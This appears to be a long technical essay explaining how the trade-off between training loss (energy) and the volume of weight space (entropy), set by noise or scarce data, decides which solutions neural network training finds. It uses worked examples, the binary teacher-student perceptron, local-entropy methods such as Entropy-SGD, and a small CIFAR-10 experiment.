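# Energy versus entropy in learning: why more noise can favour many poor solutions over few good ones

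## Energy, entropy and noise in learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which output it computes from a given input. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs fit a set of examples. The training loss, usually an average over those examples, measures how poorly the outputs fit them. Test error is the rate of mistakes on examples that were not used in training. Here a good solution means a setting of the weights with low training loss, and a poor solution means one with higher training loss, though the poor solution can have the lower test error.

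Gradient descent is the basic method for lowering the loss. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from the weights. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the examples, so in practice training mostly uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write this estimate as the true gradient plus a random error whose average is zero and whose variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size.

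Because of that error, the weights usually keep moving when SGD runs at a fixed learning rate. After long training, the frequency with which they visit each region stops changing, and these frequencies make up the stationary distribution. The usual measure of the disturbance is the minibatch noise level, which is the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Statistical physics suggests that the weights spend their time near the lowest reachable loss only when the noise is weak.

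### Free energy and the crossing temperature

A physical system in contact with heat does not simply sit in its state of lowest energy. It occupies every state with a probability that falls exponentially with the energy of the state, and the temperature sets how fast. To carry this over to learning, let the energy be the training loss L(w) of a weight setting w. The Gibbs distribution gives each setting the probability

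P(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T),

where T is the temperature, in the same units as the loss. Near T = 0 only the settings of lowest loss have any appreciable probability, and at high temperature the loss hardly matters. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, credit the physicist Elizabeth Gardner with applying this machinery to learning. Their example is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. The energy counts the examples that the perceptron gets wrong. As the temperature goes to zero, the distribution becomes uniform over all the weight settings that get every example right, and physicists can then calculate how much room those settings take up.

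Now group the settings into kinds. Suppose that a kind of solution comprises N settings, all with loss L. Its total probability is proportional to N exp(−L/T), which is the same as exp(−(L − T ln N)/T). The entropy S of the kind is ln N, and its free energy is

F = L − TS.

The kind of solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Physicists apply the same formula to a whole distribution by replacing L with the average loss. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, in which equilibrium at a fixed temperature is the distribution that minimises F.

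Two kinds of solution are equally probable when their free energies are equal. Setting L(good) − T S(good) equal to L(poor) − T S(poor) and solving for T gives the crossing temperature:

T* = (L(poor) − L(good)) / (S(poor) − S(good)).

Above T*, the poor but more numerous kind of solution is more probable than the good kind. If the poor kind is not more numerous, the good kind is more probable at every positive temperature.

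If one setting has loss 0 and a million settings have loss 1, the entropies are 0 and ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, so the crossing temperature is 1/13.8, or about 0.072. At a temperature of 0.05, the million poor settings together have 0.2% of the probability; at 0.1, they have 98%. Even at 0.1, the good setting is about 22,000 times as probable as any single poor one, but the poor settings are more probable in total because there are a million of them.

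Weights in most networks vary continuously, so volume replaces the count of solutions. For example, a good solution might be the floor of a narrow valley, with loss 0 and curvature 100 in each of 10 directions, so that a displacement x along one direction adds ½ × 100 × x² to the loss. The poor solution is the floor of a wide valley with loss 0.1 and curvature 1. Summing exp(−loss/T) over a valley gives a factor √(2πT/curvature) for each direction. The wide valley's sum is therefore larger by a factor of 10 per direction, or 10¹⁰ in all, but its higher floor multiplies that sum by exp(−0.1/T). The two sums are equal at T* = 0.1/(5 ln 100), or about 0.0043. With 1,000 directions and everything else the same, they are equal at about 0.000043.

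Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) give the general rule behind this example in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*. Apart from a constant, the entropy of a minimum is minus half the sum of the logarithms of its curvatures. The rule fails where a curvature is exactly zero, which they note is common in networks with more weights than examples.

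Differences in valley width also push the weights as they move. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider a particle in a valley with loss ½g(y)x². The floor is level along y, but the steepness of the walls varies. Random kicks keep x moving with variance T/g(y), where T is the temperature. The average slope along y is then (T/2) × g′(y)/g(y), exactly as if the floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y). (The paper's formula omits the ½.) The particle therefore drifts toward the wide part of the valley, even though the loss is the same everywhere on the floor. The drift disappears at zero temperature.

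### Why the number of weights matters

In the second example, the crossing temperature fell a hundredfold when the number of directions rose a hundredfold. This is because the entropy is a sum over directions, whereas the loss is an average over examples and need not grow with the size of the network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. Even a valley only 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume when there are 1,000 directions, and with a million directions the ratio has more than 4,300 digits.

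Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) made the same argument from trained networks in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained one classifier of photographed house numbers in the ordinary way and a second with an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on additional images. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but the first scored 97.1% on test data and the second 28.2%. In cross-sections of the loss, the second network's valley was narrower, though not dramatically. They argue that a random search finds a region with probability proportional to its volume, and that in so many dimensions a modest difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. In that study, a "bad" solution is one that does poorly on test data. Both networks fit the training set, so there is almost no difference in energy between them for temperature to trade off against entropy.

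The arithmetic can mislead because it assumes that one valley is wider in every direction, or nearly every direction. In a real pair of solutions, one valley may be wider in some directions and narrower in others, and only the sum of the logarithms of the widths matters.

### Three quantities under the name of entropy

The entropy in the first example comes from the number of distinct solutions, a million settings, while in the second it comes from the width of the valleys. Both are logarithms of an amount of weight space, but measuring one can miss the other. Fan and colleagues encountered this problem. On image data, training reliably found minima with large volumes. In two other tasks, one of them arithmetic with remainders, it found minima with smaller volumes than alternatives the researchers had produced with more data. They suggest that a class of many small minima may have the largest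 total volume, in which case measuring minima one at a time would miss their combined volume.

The number of flat directions also matters. A solution is degenerate if its weights can change in many directions with little or no change in loss. Around a minimum with d curved directions, the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε shrinks as ε to the power d/2, and perfectly flat directions, if their extent is limited, add nothing to the exponent. Ignoring constant factors, a solution with 6 curved directions therefore has 1/ε² times the volume of one with 10, which is ten thousand times at ε = 0.01 and a hundred million times at ε = 0.0001. Unlike the entropy advantage from greater width, which is fixed, this advantage grows as the temperature falls, but only logarithmically, so a good solution still prevails over a degenerate poor one at a low enough temperature. The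 learning coefficient generalises d/2 to minima of any shape and is lower for more degenerate solutions.

When weights are discrete, there is no curvature to measure, so researchers count nearby solutions instead. *Local entropy* is the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance of a chosen one. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), physicists introduced it for the binary perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1, because the solutions that algorithms found tended to have others nearby, contrary to the equilibrium calculation. The total number of solutions was therefore a poor guide to where training would end.

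### Four things under the name of noise

The theory was made for Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the full gradient and adds a random kick whose typical size is the same in every direction and at every point in weight space. If the kick to each weight has variance 2ηT, where η is the learning rate, then for small steps the stationary distribution is the Gibbs distribution at temperature T. The experimenter chooses T directly. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) adopts the continuous-time version mainly for this reason, and lists the ways that version differs from SGD.

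Minibatch noise comes from sampling examples. If it too were constant and equal in all directions, with variance σ² for each component of the gradient, an SGD step would add noise of variance η²σ² to each weight. Setting this equal to 2ηT gives T = ησ²/2. Since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the temperature would be proportional to the minibatch noise level. Sadrtdinov and colleagues derive this formula for networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, assuming the noise is equal in all directions. Lavie and colleagues also limit the "effective temperature" to special cases.

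Minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. For losses that are negative log probabilities, Zhang and colleagues show that its covariance near a minimum follows the curvature. The noise is therefore strongest in the steepest directions, and SGD leaves narrow valleys more easily than it would if noise of the same average size were equal in all directions. This complicates experiments on width. Di Carlo and colleagues, for instance, joined pairs of trained image classifiers by paths of low loss through weight space, placed a network partway along such a path and confined SGD to it. The weights moved back to the flatter ends, even over a stretch where the loss rose. They moved faster with smaller batches and, after correction for the larger steps, with higher learning rates. The experiment shows that noise can move a network toward flatter regions even when the loss increases,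 but not whether a Gibbs distribution is responsible, because the stronger noise in steep directions also favours flat regions.

Scarce data acts as a temperature, even without random motion. Bayesian inference gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data given those weights. With P examples and an average loss L equal to the negative log probability per example, the second factor is exp(−PL), a Gibbs factor with T = 1/P. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) explains that this identification is natural because a few examples leave many weight settings plausible, as heat leaves many states accessible, while a large sample confines the weights to a small region. In the two-valley example with 10 directions and a flat prior, the wide, worse valley is more probable when there are fewer than about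 230 examples. With 1,000 directions, the threshold is about 23,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore define temperature as the number of weights per example and measure entropy per weight.

Wrong or noisy labels are a different kind of noise because they change the loss itself, and with it the energy of every solution, while the temperature can stay the same. When Fan and colleagues trained image classifiers with additional mislabelled examples, numbering as little as 3% of the original training set, the minima they reached usually had noticeably smaller volumes. Labels also affect minibatch noise indirectly. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient on each example is zero, so the choice of batch doesn't matter and the minibatch noise vanishes. If some labels are wrong and the network cannot fit them, some individual gradients remain nonzero at the minimum and the noise continues.

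### What the account assumes

The formula for the crossing temperature explains the result of a training run only if the weights follow something like a Gibbs distribution, the noise in training acts as the temperature of that distribution, poor solutions outnumber good ones, and training lasts long enough to reach equilibrium.

The best general support for a Gibbs-like distribution under SGD is a theorem in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024). It shows that for small learning rates, SGD visits minima and other points where the gradient of the loss is zero with approximately Gibbs probabilities. The learning rate is the temperature, and the energies depend on both the loss and the noise. For Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², the energy is twice the loss divided by σ², which agrees with T = ησ²/2. Two features limit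 how far the theorem supports the present account. First, it does not capture the effect of entropy, because it keeps only the leading term as the learning rate goes to zero, where differences in loss outweigh any fixed difference in width. Second, when the noise varies from place to place, the minimum with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss, so SGD can favour a poor solution even if it is neither wider nor more common.

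Thermodynamic behaviour in an experiment also does not prove that a Gibbs distribution produced it. The ideal-gas analogy in Sadrtdinov and colleagues predicts a relation between how the entropy responds to one training setting and how the size of the weights responds to the temperature. This relation held to within about 3% in an image classifier. But *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives the same relation from a symmetry of the training dynamics, without assuming anything about the form of the distribution.

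The idea that minibatch noise is a temperature has met stronger criticism. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) counts noise as a temperature only if it is equal in all directions and independent of the current weights, so that a Gibbs distribution results. It tests six ordinary training controls, including the learning rate and the batch size, and finds that none qualifies. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) object that the learning rate scales the downhill motion as well as the random motion, and that raising it can make training steadier. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols corrupted. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas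 in a simple perceptron it led to larger ones. They attribute the difference to the finite size of the steps, which acts like a penalty on squared gradients added to the training loss (an entropic loss) and moves a network with many minima to regions where the updates fluctuate less. On this evidence the learning rate is not a temperature, although a higher one may still favour flatter solutions.

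Two papers get round this difficulty in different ways. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, correct the minibatch noise by adjusting artificial masses and friction until the network samples a Gibbs distribution at a chosen temperature. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, leave SGD unchanged and infer the temperature from how much the average loss changes per unit change in entropy when the learning rate varies. This method requires loss and entropy to settle during training. In networks large enough to fit all the training data, both were still falling at low learning rates when the runs ended, so they instead defined temperature as the ratio of the two changes over the course of training. This temperature decayed toward zero, as one would expect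 if the noise dies out at the minimum.

No general rule determines whether poor solutions outnumber good ones. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of handwritten digits and compared their loss on the 1% portion. All three fitted that portion, but the network trained on it alone lay in by far the largest volume and had the highest test error. In this case, the solutions that did worse on new data were clearly more numerous. Whether solutions with higher training loss are also more numerous needs separate evidence in each case.

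The remaining premise concerns time. A metastable state does not have the lowest free energy, but the system takes a long time to leave it. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) calculate how long SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum when others lie in the way. For Gaussian noise of constant variance, the average number of steps grows roughly as exp(2Δ/(ησ²)), or exp(Δ/T) with temperature T = ησ²/2, where Δ is the highest climb the run may have to make, including climbs out of minima off the direct route. In a two-dimensional test with three minima and 500 runs at each learning rate, the times followed the predicted exponential closely. If Δ is 1, halving the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average from about 22,000 steps to about 485 million, ignoring constant factors. In some large physical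 models the barriers grow without limit as the system grows, and Advani and colleagues note that such a system never leaves the valley in which it starts.

A network can end at a poor solution because entropy favours that solution or because a barrier keeps the network from leaving it. If entropy is the cause, a run started from the good solution should drift away, and lowering the noise below the crossing temperature should eventually bring it back. If a barrier is the cause, a run started from the good solution stays there, and more noise helps other runs reach it.

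## A binary perceptron learning from a teacher

The competition between energy and entropy can be calculated exactly when one perceptron, the student, learns from correct answers supplied by another, the teacher, and every weight in both is +1 or −1. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) analyses such learning as a random process that leads to a Gibbs distribution over students.

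The teacher has N fixed weights and labels random inputs yes or no. The student receives αN of these inputs with the teacher's labels, so α is the number of examples per weight. The student's energy is the number of examples on which its label differs from the teacher's. Because this is a total rather than an average, the temperature T is measured in errors. A simple training procedure picks one of the student's weights at random and flips its sign. It keeps the flip if the number of errors does not rise, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(−increase/T). After a long time, the procedure visits each setting of the weights with its Gibbs probability at the chosen temperature.

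### Energy and entropy at a given overlap

The overlap R is the average, over all N positions, of the student's weight times the teacher's. The fraction of wrong weights is (1 − R)/2, so R is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 when half the weights are wrong.

The overlap also determines the test error. A perceptron divides the space of inputs with a plane perpendicular to its weight vector, and the student and teacher disagree on inputs that fall between their planes. The angle between the planes is arccos(R), so the student misclassifies a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs.

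The number of students at overlap R is the number of ways to choose which weights are wrong. For large N its logarithm, divided by N, is

s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

This entropy falls from 0.693 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where there is only one student. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the same derivation, though its printed formula adds the bracket instead of subtracting it.

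The energy is harder, because the number of training errors depends on which examples the student happened to receive. The difficulty disappears when T and α are both large and their ratio is fixed. Chance differences between the training error and the test error then have a negligible effect on the Gibbs probabilities, and the energy is simply αN arccos(R)/π. In this limit a student that is good on the training data is equally good on new data. Multiplying the number of students at overlap R by the Gibbs factor of each gives a total probability proportional to exp(−N g(R)), where

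g(R) = (α/T) · arccos(R)/π − s(R).

This is the free energy per weight, divided by T. Only the ratio α/T matters, so doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the number of examples.

### The jump

The perfect student, at R = 1, has g = 0 at every temperature. To find the competing group of poor students, set the slope of g to zero, which gives

α/T = π √(1 − R²) artanh(R).

The right-hand side rises from zero at R = 0 to a maximum of 2.082 at R = 0.834, then falls to zero at R = 1. The equation therefore has two solutions when α/T is below 2.082. The one with the smaller overlap is a minimum of g and corresponds to the poor students. The other is the top of a barrier between them and the perfect student. The table tracks the minimum for the poor students as the temperature falls, using the formula with 19 examples per weight.

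| α/T | T | Error of poor students | Energy term | Entropy s | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.500 | 12.7 | 33.3% | 0.499 | 0.561 | −0.062 |
| 1.696 | 11.2 | 30.3% | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0 |
| 1.900 | 10.0 | 26.4% | 0.502 | 0.444 | +0.058 |
| 2.082 | 9.1 | 18.6% | 0.388 | 0.287 | +0.101 |

At α/T = 1.9, the perfect student has a lower free energy than the poor minimum. With N = 1,000, it is about 10²⁵ times as probable as all the students around that minimum together, ignoring factors that do not grow exponentially with N. If the temperature is raised until α/T = 1.5, the students with a quarter of their weights wrong and 33% error are instead together about 10²⁷ times as probable as the perfect one. Each of them is still about 10²¹⁷ times less probable than the perfect student, but there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them.

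The free energies of the poor students and the perfect student cross at α/T = 1.696. With 19 examples per weight (α = 19), the poor students at the crossing make 5.76 more errors per weight than the perfect student and have 0.514 more entropy per weight, so the crossing temperature is 5.76/0.514, or 11.2. Kinzel reports that the crossing is at α/T = 1.69 and that the poor minimum disappears at 2.08, and credits the result to Seung and colleagues.

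At the crossing, the most probable error jumps between 30% and zero. Physicists call this a first-order transition. As when water freezes, the favoured state changes abruptly, and the old state can persist for some time past the crossing. Unlike in the two-valley example, where the poor kind of solution was fixed, its error here changes smoothly with temperature on either side of the jump.

### Stuck among the poor students

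Between α/T = 1.696 and 2.082, the perfect student is favoured, but the poor students are metastable. A student that starts from random weights at α/T = 1.9 improves until its overlap is about 0.67. To improve further, it must pass through an overlap of 0.93, where g is 0.018 higher. On the way there, each gain in accuracy lowers the energy, but the loss of entropy outweighs this because few nearby students are better and most of the available flips lead away from the teacher.

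Ignoring constant factors, the wait grows as exp(0.018N), which is about 60 million steps for 1,000 weights and about 10⁷⁸ for 10,000. Above 2.082 there is no barrier, and the free energy falls all the way to the perfect student.

The perfect student can be metastable too. With 10,000 weights, a single wrong weight already causes errors on 0.64% of inputs. At α/T = 1.9 this raises the energy divided by temperature by 121, while the choice of which weight is wrong adds only ln 10,000, or 9.2, in entropy. At every temperature, the energy term outweighs the entropy gain for the first few wrong weights, so R = 1 remains a minimum of the free energy. At α/T = 1.5 the barrier to leaving it is 0.040 per weight, and a run with 1,000 weights started from the perfect student would stay there for something like 10¹⁷ steps. Starting a run from the good solution is therefore a one-sided test, because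 in this model the run can stay there even though entropy overwhelmingly favours the poor students.

### Zero temperature

At T = 0, only the students that fit every example remain, and they differ only in test error. The competition is now between the number of students at each test error and their probability of fitting all the examples.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues prove this in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. A student with test error ε fits all αN random examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). The expected number of students with that error that fit them all is therefore about exp(N[s + α ln(1 − ε)]), where s is the entropy at error ε. Above α = 1.448, the exponent is negative for every imperfect student, and almost certainly only the teacher's weights fit all the examples. A bound that uses only the total number of students, 2ᴺ, would require a number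 of examples proportional to N^(3/2). For 10,000 weights, that is about a million examples instead of about 14,500.

By the same formula, at one example per weight, almost certainly no imperfect student with a test error below about 8.5% fits all the data. A search therefore can't approach the perfect student through nearly perfect ones that also fit all the data.

The actual threshold is lower, at α = 1.245 according to the replica method, a technique from physics that gives the typical number of survivors but relies on unproved steps. Haussler and colleagues note that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with this value. Lyuu and Rivin confirm in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the expected number of imperfect survivors is still exponentially large between 1.245 and 1.448. However, a few unusual sets of examples account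 for this large average, and a typical set leaves no imperfect survivors.

*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) credits physicists including Gardner and Derrida, Györgyi, and Sompolinsky and colleagues with discovering the transition. Its own rigorous proof needed 2.0821 examples per weight, which is numerically equal to the α/T at which the poor minimum disappears at high temperature.

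Training can also stall here. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, report that the perfect student coexists with a metastable spin-glass state with a great many valleys separated by barriers. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, place this regime between α = 1.245 and 1.5. The best practical algorithms they know of do well except when α is between roughly 1 and 1.5. In the upper part of that range, the data already determine the teacher uniquely, but the algorithms have trouble finding it.

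### Why continuous weights improve smoothly

Suppose the weights can take any real values, provided the weight vector has a fixed length. The students then form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. Those at overlap R lie on a slice of radius √(1 − R²), so their entropy per weight is ½ ln(1 − R²), apart from a constant. This entropy falls without limit as R approaches 1, because an exact copy of the teacher occupies no volume.

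With the same high-temperature energy, the free energy now has a single minimum, at an error of

arctan(πT/α)/π.

The generalization error is 35.8% at α/T = 1.5, 32.7% at 1.9 and 9.7% at 10. For large α/T it is close to T/α. There is no jump and no barrier, and the student never becomes perfect with a finite number of examples.

The difference comes from the region near the teacher. In both models, the energy rises in proportion to θ, the small angle between student and teacher. A continuous student's entropy varies as ln θ, which falls without limit as θ approaches 0, so the entropy gained by moving some distance from the teacher always outweighs the added energy. In the binary model, the fraction of wrong weights is about θ²/4, and the entropy gained is only of order θ² ln(1/θ). Close to the teacher, this is too little to offset the energy of the errors. More generally, Sompolinsky and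 colleagues find that if the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights, the test error eventually falls as the inverse of the number of examples, whereas with discrete weights it can drop suddenly to zero.

### Solutions that the count misses

Counting is less reliable in the problem that led physicists to introduce local entropy. That problem has no teacher, and a binary perceptron must store random patterns, each labelled yes or no by a coin toss. A solution is a setting of the weights that gets every label right.

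The replica method predicts that solutions exist up to 0.833 patterns per weight. *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (2024) describes a proof, begun by Ding and Sun, that the capacity is at least this large, subject to some numerical assumptions. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.9963. Mathematicians have since derived an upper bound that matches the prediction, again under numerical conditions.

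Below capacity there are exponentially many solutions, but the typical one is isolated, and reaching another means flipping a number of weights proportional to N. Searches that change a few weights at a time should therefore take exponentially long, and ordinary Monte Carlo searches get trapped. Yet Baldassi and colleagues list four algorithms that solve the problem with between 0.69 and 0.75 patterns per weight, in a time that grows almost in proportion to N.

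Starting from a solution found by one of these algorithms, they flipped single weights at random, accepting only flips that kept every pattern correctly classified. This random walk reached distances proportional to N, which is impossible from an isolated solution. The number of solutions around the starting point also grew exponentially with N.

The ordinary calculation misses these clusters because they contain a vanishing fraction of all solutions. To detect them, Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by the number of other solutions at distance d from it, raised to a power y. At y = 0 every solution counts equally and the isolated ones dominate. As y increases, solutions in crowded regions come to dominate instead. The exponent y acts like an inverse temperature, with local entropy (the logarithm of that number of solutions) in place of negative energy.

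The calculation finds dense clusters at every load below capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, almost every setting of the weights is a solution. Above about 0.77 patterns per weight the calculation behaves differently, and the researchers suggest that the clusters break into separate pieces that are hard to find. That would fit the capacities of the known algorithms, which are all lower. The evidence is strong but not a proof, because the simplest version of the replica method gives impossible answers when y is too large, so the researchers used the largest value that gave consistent ones. There is stronger support for the isolation of typical solutions. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Equivalence between algorithmic instability and transition to replica symmetry breaking*, note that mathematicians have since proved it for some perceptron problems.

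*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision*, a 2016 follow-up, finds the same mixture of isolated and clustered solutions when each weight can take several values instead of two and cannot change sign.

All the solutions have zero training loss, so at zero temperature their free energies differ only in entropy, and the isolated ones would dominate at equilibrium. The algorithms never reach equilibrium, so they can find other solutions. The metastable students also fail to reach equilibrium, but here that failure helps the learner. When Baldassi and colleagues returned to the teacher model, typical solutions were again isolated, and the algorithms found solutions with lower test error than the typical ones.

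### Searching for dense regions

Local entropy can also guide a search. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, train several copies of a network with an attraction between them. The copies can all have low error while staying close together in a dense region of solutions, but not around an isolated one. The attraction starts weak and grows, so the copies first search for a broad region and then for a solution inside it.

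They compared this with simulated annealing, an ordinary Monte Carlo search in which the temperature gradually falls, on a binary perceptron with 0.3 patterns per weight. With three coupled copies, the number of steps grew roughly as N to the power 1.7, where N is the number of weights. Without the coupling, it grew exponentially. At 6,401 weights, the uncoupled search solved none of the problems in a reasonable time, and the researchers estimated that a solution would take about 3 billion steps.

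The method also worked with SGD on a small two-layer network of 1,605 binary weights. With seven coupled copies, the network could learn almost 0.6 patterns per weight, up from 0.3. Noise was essential because the coupled system has its lowest energy when all the copies collapse onto a single solution, whether or not that solution is isolated. The randomness of SGD keeps the copies apart, so they respond to the amount of room around a solution.

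Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, extend local entropy to networks with continuous weights, where there are no separate solutions to count. For a network with weights x and loss f, they define it as

F(x, γ) = ln ∫ exp(−f(x′) − (γ/2)|x − x′|²) dx′.

The integral adds up the Gibbs factors of all weight settings x′, at temperature 1, and the second term discounts those far from x. A large γ confines the sum to a small neighbourhood. F therefore combines loss with width, and is a negative free energy of the neighbourhood, despite its name.

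The two valleys with 10 directions show how γ sets the balance between loss and width. The narrow valley had a curvature of 100, and the wide one had a curvature of 1 and a loss that was higher by 0.1. At the floor of a valley with loss L and curvature c, F = −L − 5 ln(c + γ), apart from a constant that is the same for both. The wide valley has the larger F as long as γ is below about 4,900. Above that value, the narrow valley has the larger F, because the neighbourhood is too small for the difference in width to outweigh the difference in loss.

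Entropy-SGD climbs F instead of descending the loss. The gradient of F is γ times the difference between the average of x′ and x, so the algorithm only needs to estimate an average. It does so with an inner loop:

1. Starting from the current weights x, it takes between 5 and 20 noisy gradient steps on minibatches, with an extra pull back toward x.
2. It keeps a running average of the positions visited, which gives more weight to the later ones.
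3. It moves x toward that average and starts again.

If two nearby valleys have about the same loss, the average lies closer to the wider one, and x moves in that direction.

Chaudhari and colleagues report that Entropy-SGD reached test errors comparable to those of standard methods on image and text tasks, and trained recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, about twice as fast as SGD. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* later tested Entropy-SGD and a version with coupled copies on larger image classifiers. With a suitable training schedule, both consistently found flatter minima and lowered the test error. These results support the link between wide regions and low test error. They are weaker evidence about ordinary SGD, which has no term that rewards width, so its minima need to be measured separately.

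## A small image classifier and the width of its minima

Zhang and colleagues applied the phrase "energy-entropy competition" to SGD in 2018. They argued that SGD ends up in wide minima even though nothing in the algorithm explicitly favours width, and that wide minima predict new data well. They tested this on a network small enough that they could compute the curvature of its loss in every direction. They used a Bayesian calculation to explain why a wide minimum can be better than a narrower one with lower training loss, and a separate analysis of minibatch noise to explain why SGD would find it.

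### The free energy of a minimum

Suppose that a network has N weights and P training examples, and that the examples come from some unknown best setting of the weights plus Gaussian errors. Let u(w) be the average over examples of the squared error, divided by twice the variance of those Gaussian errors. This is the energy. A Gaussian prior favours small weights, and h(w) is its penalty per weight. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weight setting given the data (the posterior) is

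p(w) ∝ exp(−P u(w) − N h(w)).

The best prediction for a new example averages over all weight settings with these probabilities. Most of the probability lies near minima of u + (N/P)h, so Zhang and colleagues replace the average with a sum over minima, using a standard method called the Laplace expansion:

1. Near each minimum, they approximate u + (N/P)h by its value there plus a quadratic valley with curvatures λ₁ to λ_N.
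2. The integral across the valley in direction i is √(2π/(Pλᵢ)). Multiplying over all directions gives a factor common to every minimum, which drops out, and the product of all the 1/√λᵢ.
3. That product equals exp(Ns), where s = −(1/2N) Σ ln λᵢ. This is minus half the mean log curvature, and they read it as the entropy per weight.
4. The total probability of the valley is then proportional to exp(−PF), with

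F = u + (N/P)(h − s).

The temperature is therefore N/P, the number of weights per example, and neither the learning rate nor the batch size appears in it.

The classifier had 1,320 weights and was trained on 500 images, so the temperature was 2.64. If one minimum has curvatures 10% lower than another in every direction, its entropy per weight is 0.053 higher. Leaving the prior aside, this wider minimum has the lower free energy as long as its loss per image is no more than 0.14 higher. With 12,000 images, the temperature would be 0.11 and the largest allowable difference in loss would be only 0.006 per image.

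The first step is safest when the amount of data grows while the number of weights stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues let both grow together, so errors in the quadratic approximation can add up across many directions.

### Why SGD should leave narrow valleys

For a batch of b examples, the covariance of the minibatch noise is (1/b)(1 − b/P) times the covariance of the single-example gradients. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so the covariance of the single-example gradients is approximately the average product of each example's gradient with itself. When the loss is a negative log probability, this average is the Fisher information, which Zhang and colleagues equate with the matrix of curvatures. The noise variance along any direction is then proportional to the curvature in that direction.

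When the noise is equally strong in all directions, it adds the same average loss, T/2, in each direction, regardless of curvature. If the noise variance σ² is instead proportional to curvature, so is the temperature T = ησ²/2. The noise then adds a hundred times as much loss on average in a direction with curvature 100 as in one with curvature 1. SGD should therefore escape from narrow minima more easily than from wide ones.

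Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the step from Fisher information to curvature is exact only if the network gives every training label a probability of 1, which a standard classifier can do only with infinitely large weights. They instead observe that replacing a training example with a similar one of the same class changes a layer's output in the same way as a small shift in that layer's weights. The difference between two minibatch gradients is then roughly the curvature for each example times such a shift, so the noise variance depends on the average of the squared curvature over examples, whereas the overall curvature is the plain average.

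In single layers of trained networks, they found that the noise variance rose as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the usual negative-log-probability loss for classifiers. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. The correction therefore strengthens the 2018 argument as it applies to classifiers.

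### Airplanes and automobiles

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues kept only the airplanes and automobiles, shrank the pictures to 10×10 pixels and trained a fully connected network to tell the two apart. They compared three training methods at a learning rate of 0.1, with 50 runs of each from different random weights:

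- SGD with batches of 50, for 8,000 passes through the data, or 80,000 steps.
- Gradient descent on all 500 images, for 80,000 steps.
- The same gradient descent with artificial noise. The noise on each weight had the same variance as the minibatch noise on that weight, but was independent of the noise on the others.

After the noisy phase of the first and third methods, they ran plain descent until every component of the gradient was below 0.00003, to compare curvatures at points where the loss had levelled off.

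The artificial noise is a useful control because steep directions usually combine many weights, so if the noise is independent for each weight, it no longer lines up with those directions. Its size is unclear, because the text describes it as equal to SGD's, but the printed update rule does not multiply it by the learning rate, which would make it ten times as large.

On average, SGD reached solutions with higher entropy than either alternative. The paper shows the distributions but does not quantify the difference. Among the SGD solutions, those with higher entropy tended to make fewer mistakes on 2,000 images outside the training set.

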